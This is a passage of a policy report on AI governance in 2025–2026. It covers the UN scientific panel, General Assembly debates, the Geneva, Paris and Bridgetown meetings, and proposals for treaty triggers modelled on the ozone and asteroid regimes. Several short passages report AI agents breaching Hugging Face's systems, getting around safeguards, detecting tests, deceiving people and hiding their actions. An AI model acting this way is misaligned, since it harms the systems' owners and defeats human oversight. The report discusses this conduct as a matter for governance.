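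The report also cites METR's 2025 study of time horizons. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in February 2025, ten doublings would bring it to about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the end of 2030. An agent that could finish projects of that length half the time would transform the software industry. But METR's tasks came mainly from software work, so the trend is weak evidence about teaching, management and most of the other cognitive work in the report's definition of AGI.

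However, the panel's case for starting early holds even if the probability of AGI arriving soon is low. It argued that governments would take years to set up national and international rules, so they had to begin before anyone could be sure that AGI was coming. The UN's own record supports this, since about 21 months passed between the agreement to create a scientific panel and that panel's first report. If AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, waiting for near-certainty would risk leaving no time to negotiate.

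The panel asked for an Assembly session specifically on AGI, to consider a global observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

Some press coverage overstated the report's authority. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* named the Council of Presidents but attributed the warning to the United Nations. Readers could reasonably have concluded that governments had agreed to the warning, but no UN organ had adopted it. The mistake makes it easier for a government to dismiss conclusions it dislikes, because it can truthfully say that the UN never issued such a warning.

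### What followed, up to May 2026

The former presidents submitted the report to the Assembly's president, and The Millennium Project expected official briefings within months (*High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025). In September 2025, Glenn discussed the report with the Council of Presidents in New York, and Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president, joined them for dinner. Glenn recalls in *Mini Trip Report* (2025) that the conversation covered AGI governance and the idea that the UN's new scientific panel should have a working group on it. Glenn also wrote that arrangements were under way to brief member states.

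The Millennium Project's *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025) listed the report as an expected topic at that month's Security Council debate. But in November, Glenn was still asking audiences to write to their presidents and foreign ministers to request a General Assembly session, in his slides *AGI Governance and the United Nations*. Nearly all of this information comes from the report's main promoter, who describes meetings and plans but no commitment by any state.

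In May 2026, Glenn prepared a review for the Council of Presidents. The Millennium Project's *Jerome Glenn Briefs UN Leaders and Tech Pioneers in China* (2026) describes a visit that same month. The slides for the review, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), divide AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses people at diverse cognitive tasks, which is close to the 2025 report's definition, and Glenn notes that some people think it already exists. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself repeatedly, which Glenn thinks could happen in two to five years. Later AGI is a transition to superintelligence beyond human control.

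Separating the stages is sensible because matching people at many tasks and improving without their help are different abilities. It also shows how little the original forecast had specified. A year after the report, people could argue that its prediction had already come true or that the important part was still up to five years away, and there was no agreed test to decide who was right.

The same slides include Bengio's account of the UN Panel's discussions. The panel had no working group on AGI, although one group was looking at misalignment. Most members worried more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and both academics and members with ties to industry pushed back on risks that seemed more hypothetical. Bengio expected the preliminary report to mention that AI systems deceive people, but not that this could plausibly lead to a loss of control.

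Four months later the Panel made loss of control the subject of its first brief, after OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. The breach probably changed members' priorities more than any projection had.

### The General Assembly questions the Panel

The Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly in New York on 19 June 2026, at an informal meeting of almost three hours. The resolution that created the Panel lets the co-chairs hold such a dialogue up to twice a year. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, shows that the co-chairs spent most of their opening statements on how the Panel worked. They gave no benchmark scores, doubling times or dates, because the report was not due for another 12 days.

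Four groups of states, 30 individual members and the Holy See spoke, but the United States did not. By far the most common subject was the gap between countries with computing power, data and skilled people and those without. Uruguay asked about access to technology, financing and intellectual property on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries for which Tony Oweke had negotiated. Bangladesh asked how automation would affect workers in garments and outsourced services. Nepal asked how to move data centres to renewable energy.

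A few delegations asked about future AI. Algeria noted warnings that systems were becoming too powerful and too autonomous. Russia asked how people could keep oversight when models were helping to create their successors. The European Union suggested nine subjects for briefs, beginning with recent developments in AI, and asked how the Panel would keep up between annual reports. France urged the Panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm, while India wanted it to give opportunities as much attention as risks.

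No delegation mentioned AGI, or asked when AI would reach a particular level of ability or how likely that was. Delegates may have thought the question important, but each country had only three minutes and many had more immediate problems. Still, a panel that takes its priorities from such a meeting would have little reason to produce projections with dates.

When Poland and Latvia asked which risks people underestimated most, Bengio answered that people overlooked the range of paths AI could take. He said progress might stop or continue at its current rate, and that countries should prepare for both. In answer to Russia, he said that leading companies planned to build AI that would design its own successors, and that scientists did not yet know how to make sure autonomous systems followed instructions.

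Delegates also disagreed about what the Panel was for. China, Kenya and the Philippines wanted recommendations, which China hoped would be practical and actionable. India and Switzerland wanted the Panel to stay out of policy. Bengio agreed with India, saying that recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel and make it harder to keep bias out of the evidence.

The European Union and the United Kingdom asked how the Panel handled disagreement among its members. Bengio said that at the end of the drafting, each member could refuse to sign off and have the objection stated in the report, but could not stop publication. Nobody used this option. It is a useful safeguard, though a member who objects to only one sentence may find it too drastic.

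South Korea had asked to see the report before the Global Dialogue so that delegates could prepare. The Panel published it on a Wednesday, and the Dialogue opened in Geneva the following Monday.

### The launch on 1 July 2026

Guterres introduced the preliminary report to reporters in New York and said every government would receive it that morning (United Nations, 2026). He then left, out of respect for the Panel's independence. Ressa and Bengio joined by video.

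Ressa summarised the findings by saying that progress was accelerating, power was becoming concentrated, and people could not be sure of controlling the most advanced systems. As she had done in June, she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree do not settle on the most alarming claim. That is true, but the need for agreement also excludes contested good news, so the report may understate the benefits as well.

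Bengio emphasized uncertainty more. He saw no evidence that progress had plateaued but said companies could "hit a wall" the next month. He also described a faster path, in which AI takes over more and more of AI research and each version helps build a better one. Some people at the companies thought this might be as little as 18 months to two years away, which would mean between January and July 2028. Bengio said he was agnostic about that timing.

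This was the most specific date either co-chair gave at the two meetings, in reply to a question about urgency. Reporters could not tell who at which companies held this view, how many people did, or how likely they thought it was. The date would have been much more useful in the report itself, with a source and the competing estimates.

About half of the ten reporters who asked questions wanted to know what anyone would do with the findings. According to the UN Transcripts record, Al Jazeera's correspondent asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Ressa replied that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but the Global Dialogue there could not prescribe anything either. The South African Broadcasting Corporation's correspondent asked whether the process was backwards, with policy arriving after the technology. Ressa listed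 ways to make AI companies more transparent, including independent testing and incident reporting. Neither co-chair called these recommendations, but an official looking for policies could have started with them.

AFP's correspondent said that 30 years ago the IPCC had also focused on explaining the science, that this "didn't work", and that many of its experts had since told governments what to do. She asked whether being unable to recommend anything would limit the Panel too.

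Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He gave the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen this happen had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. He added that scientists remained free to argue for policies outside the Panel, as he and Ressa do.

This addresses the worry about bias better than it addresses AFP's question of whether describing the science is enough. Ressa told AFP that governments would need courage to act under uncertainty. She also said the report favoured regulating the systems that persuade and manipulate people rather than policing individual pieces of content, which comes close to a recommendation.

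### Why there has been no special session on AGI

Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session of the General Assembly at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states (97 of 193). A single state can start the process by writing to the Secretary-General, who asks the others whether they agree. If a majority agrees within 30 days, the rules require the session to open within 15 days. The Assembly can also schedule a special session by resolution, which gives states time to negotiate an agenda and a declaration.

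The "Uniting for peace" resolution also allows an emergency session within 24 hours, but only after a veto has blocked the Security Council, so it would be poorly suited to presenting a projection about AGI.

The UN may not hold a special session quickly, even on a crisis that affects every country. In 2020 Azerbaijan, then chair of the Non-Aligned Movement (a group of about 120 mostly developing countries), asked for one on COVID-19. A majority of states agreed, and the session took place in December, about a year after the first known cases. Supporters of a session on AGI would have to persuade states to meet about a technology that, by most definitions, does not yet exist.

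The Assembly had held no special session on AGI by May 2026, when Glenn's slides still listed a request from member states as an item for discussion. Another open letter had asked for such a session through the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and former politicians. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) defends that request as anticipatory governance, in which institutions prepare for a technology before its effects are clear. But neither the letter-writers nor the Council of Presidents can make the formal request, and no member state seems to have made it.

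American opposition alone does not explain this. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and either the Group of 77 or the 117 states that voted to appoint the Panel could have supplied the 97 members needed. In June 2026 those states asked for money, training and access to AI, and many of them would probably see a session on AGI as a debate about other countries' technology.

States also already have a forum for discussing AI. In 2025 the AGI experts argued that a special session would help fulfil the UN's promise to hold a global dialogue on AI. The Global Dialogue has been fulfilling that promise since July 2026, so states can now cite the promise as a reason not to hold another meeting. The Group of 77 told the Panel's co-chairs that it wanted to avoid duplication, and Switzerland warned against fragmented efforts.

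A special session would give the Assembly no powers beyond those it has in its regular sessions. Its main benefit would be attention, especially if heads of government came. The main drawback is that diplomats from small missions, who already cover many subjects, would have to spend months preparing.

A government could propose AGI as an item for the General Assembly's regular agenda without first finding 96 others to join it in requesting a meeting. Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine proposed an item in 2009 to get the Council of Presidents' request for observer status debated.

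## What governments did with the evidence in 2026

Governments discussed AI at four meetings between July and November 2026: the Global Dialogue in Geneva, the General Assembly's high-level week in New York, a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron convened in Paris, and a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. The meetings produced statements and, in one case, commitments, but none created a legal duty for any state or company.

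A **statement** sets out a view or asks somebody to act. A **commitment** is a legally unenforceable promise about the signatory's own conduct. A **binding duty** is a legal requirement, usually with a penalty for breaking it.

The reporting of serious AI incidents is now the subject of a statement, a commitment and a law. In September, 20 countries called for it. In November, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised to strengthen it. A California state law, SB 53, already requires it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that the law's reporting provisions draw partly on the International AI Safety Report. An international assessment has therefore helped shape a binding rule, though in a state legislature rather than at the UN.

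| Meeting | Outcome | Who stands behind it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, 6–7 July | Co-chairs' summary | The two co-chairs | Statement |
| High-level week, September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, 32 countries by November | Statement |
| Paris meeting, 9 November | Paris Call for AI Security | 6 governments and 10 companies at first, 18 and 11 two weeks later | Statement with voluntary commitments |
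| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Call to Action | The UN Secretary-General and Barbados | Statement |

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* says the General Assembly created the Dialogue so that governments and others could discuss cooperation on AI and share what they had learned. UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first session. Six months of consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning the computing power, skills and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. Delegates had shown the same priorities in June, when they questioned the Panel's co-chairs in New York.

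Sources differ on how many governments attended. António Guterres spoke of 193 nations in his opening speech, probably counting every country entitled to attend. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the same audience that more than 170 countries were represented, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same number. The co-chairs later counted more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs' figure of 163 is the safest, and it implies that at least 30 UN members did not attend.

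Guterres has said that 111 of the 163 participating countries, about two thirds, had never before joined a discussion of AI governance, according to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung. He presumably meant gatherings such as the AI safety summits, which invite only some countries, since the General Assembly's own debates are open to every member. Bringing in those governments is the Dialogue's clearest achievement, although attending a meeting is a modest step.

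Each delegate received a copy of the Panel's report. Yoshua Bengio presented it at the opening plenary, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session. He left policy recommendations to the delegates. He said that AI had been doubling every few months on some measures and, as at the report's launch, that he saw no sign of a slowdown but would not predict what came next. He added that, in his own opinion, the present path was "seriously dangerous".

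The delegates heard little else about projections. The speaker for the Panel's working group on AI science and trajectories talked for a few minutes about models that sound confident when they are wrong, systems that detect when someone is testing them, and a shortage of independent audits, but she gave no doubling time, date or benchmark score. Maria Ressa presented three cases. Translation software had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. An AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most secure operating systems. A 14-year-old boy had died after months of conversation with a chatbot.

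Those cases were probably easier for ministers to remember than a growth rate. But all three concern systems that already exist. If the report's doubling times hold, a government that prepares only for those systems will be behind within a year.

Some governments addressed the pace of AI progress. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said that AI would develop rapidly, perhaps faster than anyone realised, and that countries would have to cooperate to keep up. The European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

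The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access
- gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so sustained investment is essential
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life
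- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together

None of these points is about the pace of AI progress, tests for frontier models or loss of control, although "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the Dialogue's four themes. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four points contain no red lines. They are the co-chairs' own observations, and no government voted on or signed them, so no government can breach them.

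The co-chairs left open who would pay for the capacity that everyone wanted, and which safety tests countries might share. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still consider the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other routes to cooperation narrow. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more divided. Several saw the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. They also noted that the General Assembly gave the Panel's members three-year terms but provided for only one more meeting of the Dialogue. That second meeting is in New York in May 2027, possibly on the 3rd and 4th.

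### What 135 speeches show

In 2026, leaders of 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly's annual high-level week in September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017, Gill told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg. The 2017 count seems to include Guterres, who said in Geneva that only two other leaders had used the words that year.

The count is a fair measure of attention to AI. The rise from 50 to 135 in one year is too large to be chance, and it means that most foreign ministries now think their leader should say something about AI. But the count is a poor measure of agreement, because a leader who asked for more data centres and one who asked for a ban on superintelligence would each have added one to the total. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Donald Trump mentioned AI to reject what he called a "globalist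 scheme" to control it.

The count also doesn't show that the Panel's evidence had reached anyone. The preliminary report had been out for almost 12 weeks by then, but news of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems had been out for about as long. Gill himself attributes the rising concern to such incidents.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with the support of 18 other countries and the European Commission. By 20 November, 32 states had signed it, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026). That is less than a quarter of the number that had mentioned AI from the podium, which takes less effort than signing.

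The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

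An institution that met when AI crossed a threshold would tie what governments do to what researchers measure, which nothing in the UN system does now. But "explore" is a weak commitment that a state could meet by holding a seminar. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders did not specify any thresholds or create an agency. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) was among the Call's first signatories.

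The leaders said they were acting because they had recently seen AI systems get around safeguards and enter real systems without permission, and because scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage it. They cited no trend data. The Panel released its brief on loss of control the same day, and Guterres welcomed both the call and the brief in a single post, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The leaders had presumably settled their text before the brief came out, so it's more likely that both responded to the same incidents than that one led to the other.

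### The Paris Call for AI Security

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 people, some by video. They included leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the US treasury secretary, and executives from seven AI companies, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the Paris Call, which the French presidency described as the first declaration of its kind to include commitments from companies.

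The Turkish outlet Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the first signatories, as the Canadian prime minister's office announced them:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
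- **Other organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

Britain and Sierra Leone attended but are not on that list. Japan is not on it either, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names it among the initial supporters. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed either. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

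Developers promised to publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their most advanced models, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Together they would agree on a common framework for evaluations, covering cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They would also strengthen early warnings and keep a public repository of the results that are safe to publish, in a standard format.

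Some of these promises are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed to it. A shutdown mechanism is harder to judge, because a company can say it has one and nobody will know whether it works until someone tests it on a capable agent. The signatories also agreed to study a new mechanism for international cooperation, but this does not commit them to creating one.

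The repository may turn out to be the most useful part for anyone making projections. If several developers published comparable results, including bad ones, the assessment bodies would depend less on METR's time horizons.

The French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A signatory that has done nothing by 2028 could therefore say its work is still under way. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up on it.

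As a remedy, Macron argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can enter a market, the news agency dpa-AFX reports. A government that wrote this into law would make the commitment binding on every company that wanted to sell there, including Google and Meta. It would also have to turn phrases such as "qualified outsiders" into rules a court could apply. None of the signatories has announced such a law.

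### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados invited governments, companies and scientists to Bridgetown on 23 November for a Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, and Guterres closed the summit by issuing the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, in which they urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The call is the hosts' own text, and it is not yet clear which states will endorse it.

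Guterres also asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, but news agencies reported the request differently. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing AFP, reports that he called on member states to develop the framework within the next year. dpa-AFX quotes him as calling on them to "begin discussions" on it. He may well have said both, but the first would require a finished text by November 2027, while governments could satisfy the second with one meeting that year.

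The proposal itself is still an outline. From what Guterres and Gill have said about it, the framework would include:

- a shared understanding of emerging risks, in common terms
- safety tests whose results countries can compare
- independent evaluation of advanced models
- reports of serious incidents and near misses across borders
- help for countries to test AI systems in their own languages and conditions

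Gill also raised the possibility of insurance for the remaining risks. He describes the framework as something countries can use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. Guterres likewise said in his opening speech that no single model would fit every country, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

A voluntary framework is easier to agree on, but it is hard to reconcile with the "independent and credible oversight" that Guterres wants behind it. An overseer needs access to the models, and under a voluntary framework the companies that own them can decide how much access to give. Countries could, however, adopt comparable tests and common terms without anyone's permission, and doing so would make later projections easier to check.

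Incident reports, such as a warning about a flaw in a widely used AI agent, would do little good in a country with nobody to act on them. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

Mottley proposed that governments buy AI systems only if they can switch them off, a condition that a small state could set without waiting for a framework. She also thinks that an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. The purchase condition would be enforceable as part of a contract, though the seller would owe that duty only to the buyer. Barbados is a tiny market, so a seller might refuse. A group of Caribbean governments buying together would have a better chance of getting the condition accepted.

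### Three billion dollars, and no donors yet

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help poorer countries obtain skills, data and affordable computing power. The target is about three billion dollars in initial pledges. The hosts' declaration contains no donor names or firm financial commitments, Berliner Zeitung reports.

Three billion dollars shared equally among the 134 countries of the Group of 77 would come to about $22 million each. Guterres told the Dialogue in July that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, so the target is about 0.6% of one year's investment. The money would buy very little computing power at frontier prices, but it could pay for testers, incident response teams and some shared machines. Participants at the summit suggested regional pools of specialised AI chips.

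A network of AI training and research centres, which the UN also supports, has made more progress, growing from just over 20 centres in July to 27 in five regions by November. Nominating a centre costs a government much less than paying into a fund.

Governments ranked capacity first in the Geneva consultations. If the fund for it stays empty, many of them will have less reason to work on rules for frontier models that other countries build.

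Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and has said he will urge his successor to prioritize controlling AI. Gill lists three 2027 meetings where the proposals could be put into practice: the Dialogue in New York in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The G20, a group of large economies, will meet after the one-year deadline Guterres gave governments. The Dialogue is the only UN meeting of the three, but it cannot adopt a framework. The General Assembly could adopt one by resolution if a member state wrote a draft.

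## Proposals that would tie action to evidence in advance

None of the four meetings of 2026 settled what governments would do if AI became as capable as the projections suggest. Several researchers and campaigners want governments to decide this now. They all propose some form of **trigger**, a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to take a stated action. For example, a town beside a river might decide that the duty engineer must close the underpass when the water reaches four metres at the bridge gauge, so that nobody has to argue about the traffic while the river is rising.

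A trigger needs five parts:

- an indicator that people can measure (the height of the river)
- a threshold (four metres)
- someone with the authority to declare that the indicator has crossed it (the duty engineer)
- a required action (closing the underpass)
- a check on compliance (a police patrol)

People who disagree about a forecast can still agree in advance on what evidence should trigger action. Suppose a country promises to pause training of large models if AI crosses a certain threshold, and the pause would cost 10 billion euros. A minister who sees a 5% chance of that happening expects the promise to cost 500 million euros. A minister who sees a 60% chance expects it to cost 6 billion, but also thinks the country will probably need the pause. The sceptic can therefore make the promise at a low expected cost, though a government that never expected to pause may also be the first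 to back out.

The threshold has to be low enough to leave time to respond. If danger begins at level D, the indicator doubles every T months, and the response takes R months, the threshold can be no higher than D / 2^(R/T). For example, if the indicator is the time horizon and danger begins at month-long projects (160 working hours), the Panel's doubling time of 4.6 months means that a year-long response requires a threshold of at most about 26 hours. A response that takes 21 months, as long as the UN took to get from the Global Digital Compact to the Panel's first report, requires a threshold below seven hours. By METR's central estimate, the best model had passed seven hours by February 2026.

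### How the ozone treaty turns assessments into duties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 6, its parties must review these limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics.

The parties can then tighten the limits on any chemical already in the treaty through an "adjustment". If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present and voting. Six months after the UN notifies the parties, the adjustment binds all of them without ratification, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

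The parties have used adjustments to move quickly. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, after the first assessment, they decided to end CFC use by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

Countries report their own production and consumption, but atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. A year later other scientists traced a large part of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

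The parties to the Montreal Protocol fixed the date of each review, the kind of evidence and the voting rule in advance. No threshold triggers cuts automatically, so they still have to decide each time. A similar arrangement would be useful for AI, but four years between reviews would be far too long. In that time, the time horizon would grow about 120-fold if it doubled every 7 months and about 1,400-fold if it doubled every 4.6 months. Another difference is that companies had substitutes for most uses of CFCs, while there is no substitute for frontier AI.

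### How astronomers respond to a 1% chance

In 2013 the UN General Assembly welcomed plans for two groups to deal with dangerous asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and other institutions that track them. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that might try to deflect one. The groups' agreed thresholds for action depend on both the asteroid's size and its chance of hitting the Earth.

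| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Countries start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Space agencies start planning possible missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

Mission planning starts at a lower probability than preparation on the ground because a spacecraft takes years to build and needs years to change an asteroid's path. Planning also costs little, so the groups can tolerate many false alarms. If the estimates are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach the 1% threshold will miss Earth.

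Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By late January, they put the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 at just over 1%, and the network issued its warning on 29 January 2025. The asteroid seemed to be between 40 and 90 metres across, so it might not have exceeded the 50-metre threshold for mission planning. But the rules allow astronomers to use an asteroid's brightness when they have not measured its size, and 2024 YR4 was bright enough to qualify. The space agencies discussed it in Vienna in early February and decided to wait for more observations before recommending a mission.

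NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February. It is normal for an estimate to rise and then fall like this as observations improve. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earth widths long that includes the Earth. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Better observations might shorten the line to 32 Earth widths, which raises the chance to about 3%. Once the shrinking line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

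The warning worked well even though the danger passed. Astronomers did not have to decide under pressure whether a 1% risk was worth mentioning, and governments received the same information at the same time. However, the thresholds trigger only warnings and planning, and no country has promised to launch anything.

An AI treaty with an automatic pause would need both a numerical threshold, like the one astronomers use for asteroids, and a binding duty, like the one in the ozone treaty. AI progress would also be harder to verify than an asteroid's orbit, which anyone with a good enough telescope can check, because the technology's owners may want to hide how far it has advanced.

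### A treaty based on computing power

Tested against the five parts, the main AI proposals are clearer about what to measure and check than about what the thresholds are and who declares that one has been crossed.

| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Who declares a crossing | Required action | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Computing power, then audits | For safety institutes to set | Safety institutes | Audits, then a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Chip sales, cloud records, inspections |
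| Call for AI red lines | Depends on the line | For scientists and diplomats to define | Undecided | Obey the prohibition | A possible international verification body |
| Proposals to the Council of Presidents | Progress tracked by an observatory | Risk tiers in a future convention | Undecided | Licensing or joint research, depending on the tier | Certification |

The most complete proposal is a conditional treaty, put forward by Scholefield and colleagues in 2025, that would work in two stages. First, a developer whose model exceeded a set amount of computing power would have to open it to repeated audits during development. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model with access to at least some of its inner workings, and accredited private firms could audit the company's security and management. If the institutes concluded that the risk was unacceptable, the country concerned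 would then have to make the developer pause.

Like the asteroid rules, the two stages require modest action on a weak signal and much more on a strong one. The size of a training run is a reasonable guide to which models deserve a closer look, though it is a poor measure of danger. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military AI, which the UN's own bodies may not examine. Scholefield and colleagues think it would be effective only if the United States and China join.

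They leave the number to the institutes. Computing power is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Earlier proposals for international agreements suggested thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Some added further thresholds. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is 200 times the draft treaty's lower threshold and just below its upper one.

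The European Union's AI Act already contains a trigger of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Neither law requires a developer to pause just because a model exceeds the threshold.

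The pause is the harder part of the conditional treaty to specify, because nobody has defined in numbers what level of AI risk is unacceptable. Nuclear regulators have done this for reactors. The US regulator's goal is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core, which for about 95 reactors means roughly one such accident a century. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that AI developers might likewise have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that risks stay below a set level. This would be harder to do for AI, because engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails but have no comparable record for an AI agent that hides what it is doing.

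Institutes would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps novices make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must. When the evidence is unclear, training would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's. Miotti and Wasil concede that developers cannot yet explain how their models reach conclusions, so a strict version of their rule would stop almost all training.

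### What came of the call for red lines

A red line is a prohibition, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. It becomes a trigger once people agree on how to determine whether someone has crossed it and what happens if they have. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on such lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who now co-chair the UN Panel.

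The campaign endorses no particular line, which probably made it easier to gather signatures. Its example lines vary widely in how precisely they could be applied. Inspectors could check whether a government has given AI authority to launch nuclear weapons, if that government let them in. It would be much harder to establish that an AI system finds software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles", because someone would first have to define the rate of patching.

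The examples would probably not have covered the breach at Hugging Face. The breach would not have crossed the line against systems that nobody can shut down, because people did stop OpenAI's agents. It probably would not have crossed the line against releasing dangerous hacking agents either, because OpenAI was still evaluating the agents and few lawyers would call Hugging Face critical infrastructure. Yet the incident worried governments more than any other that year. A list of forbidden catastrophes gives poor early warning unless it also includes the lesser events that might come first.

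The campaign suggested several steps towards its deadline.

| Suggested step | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
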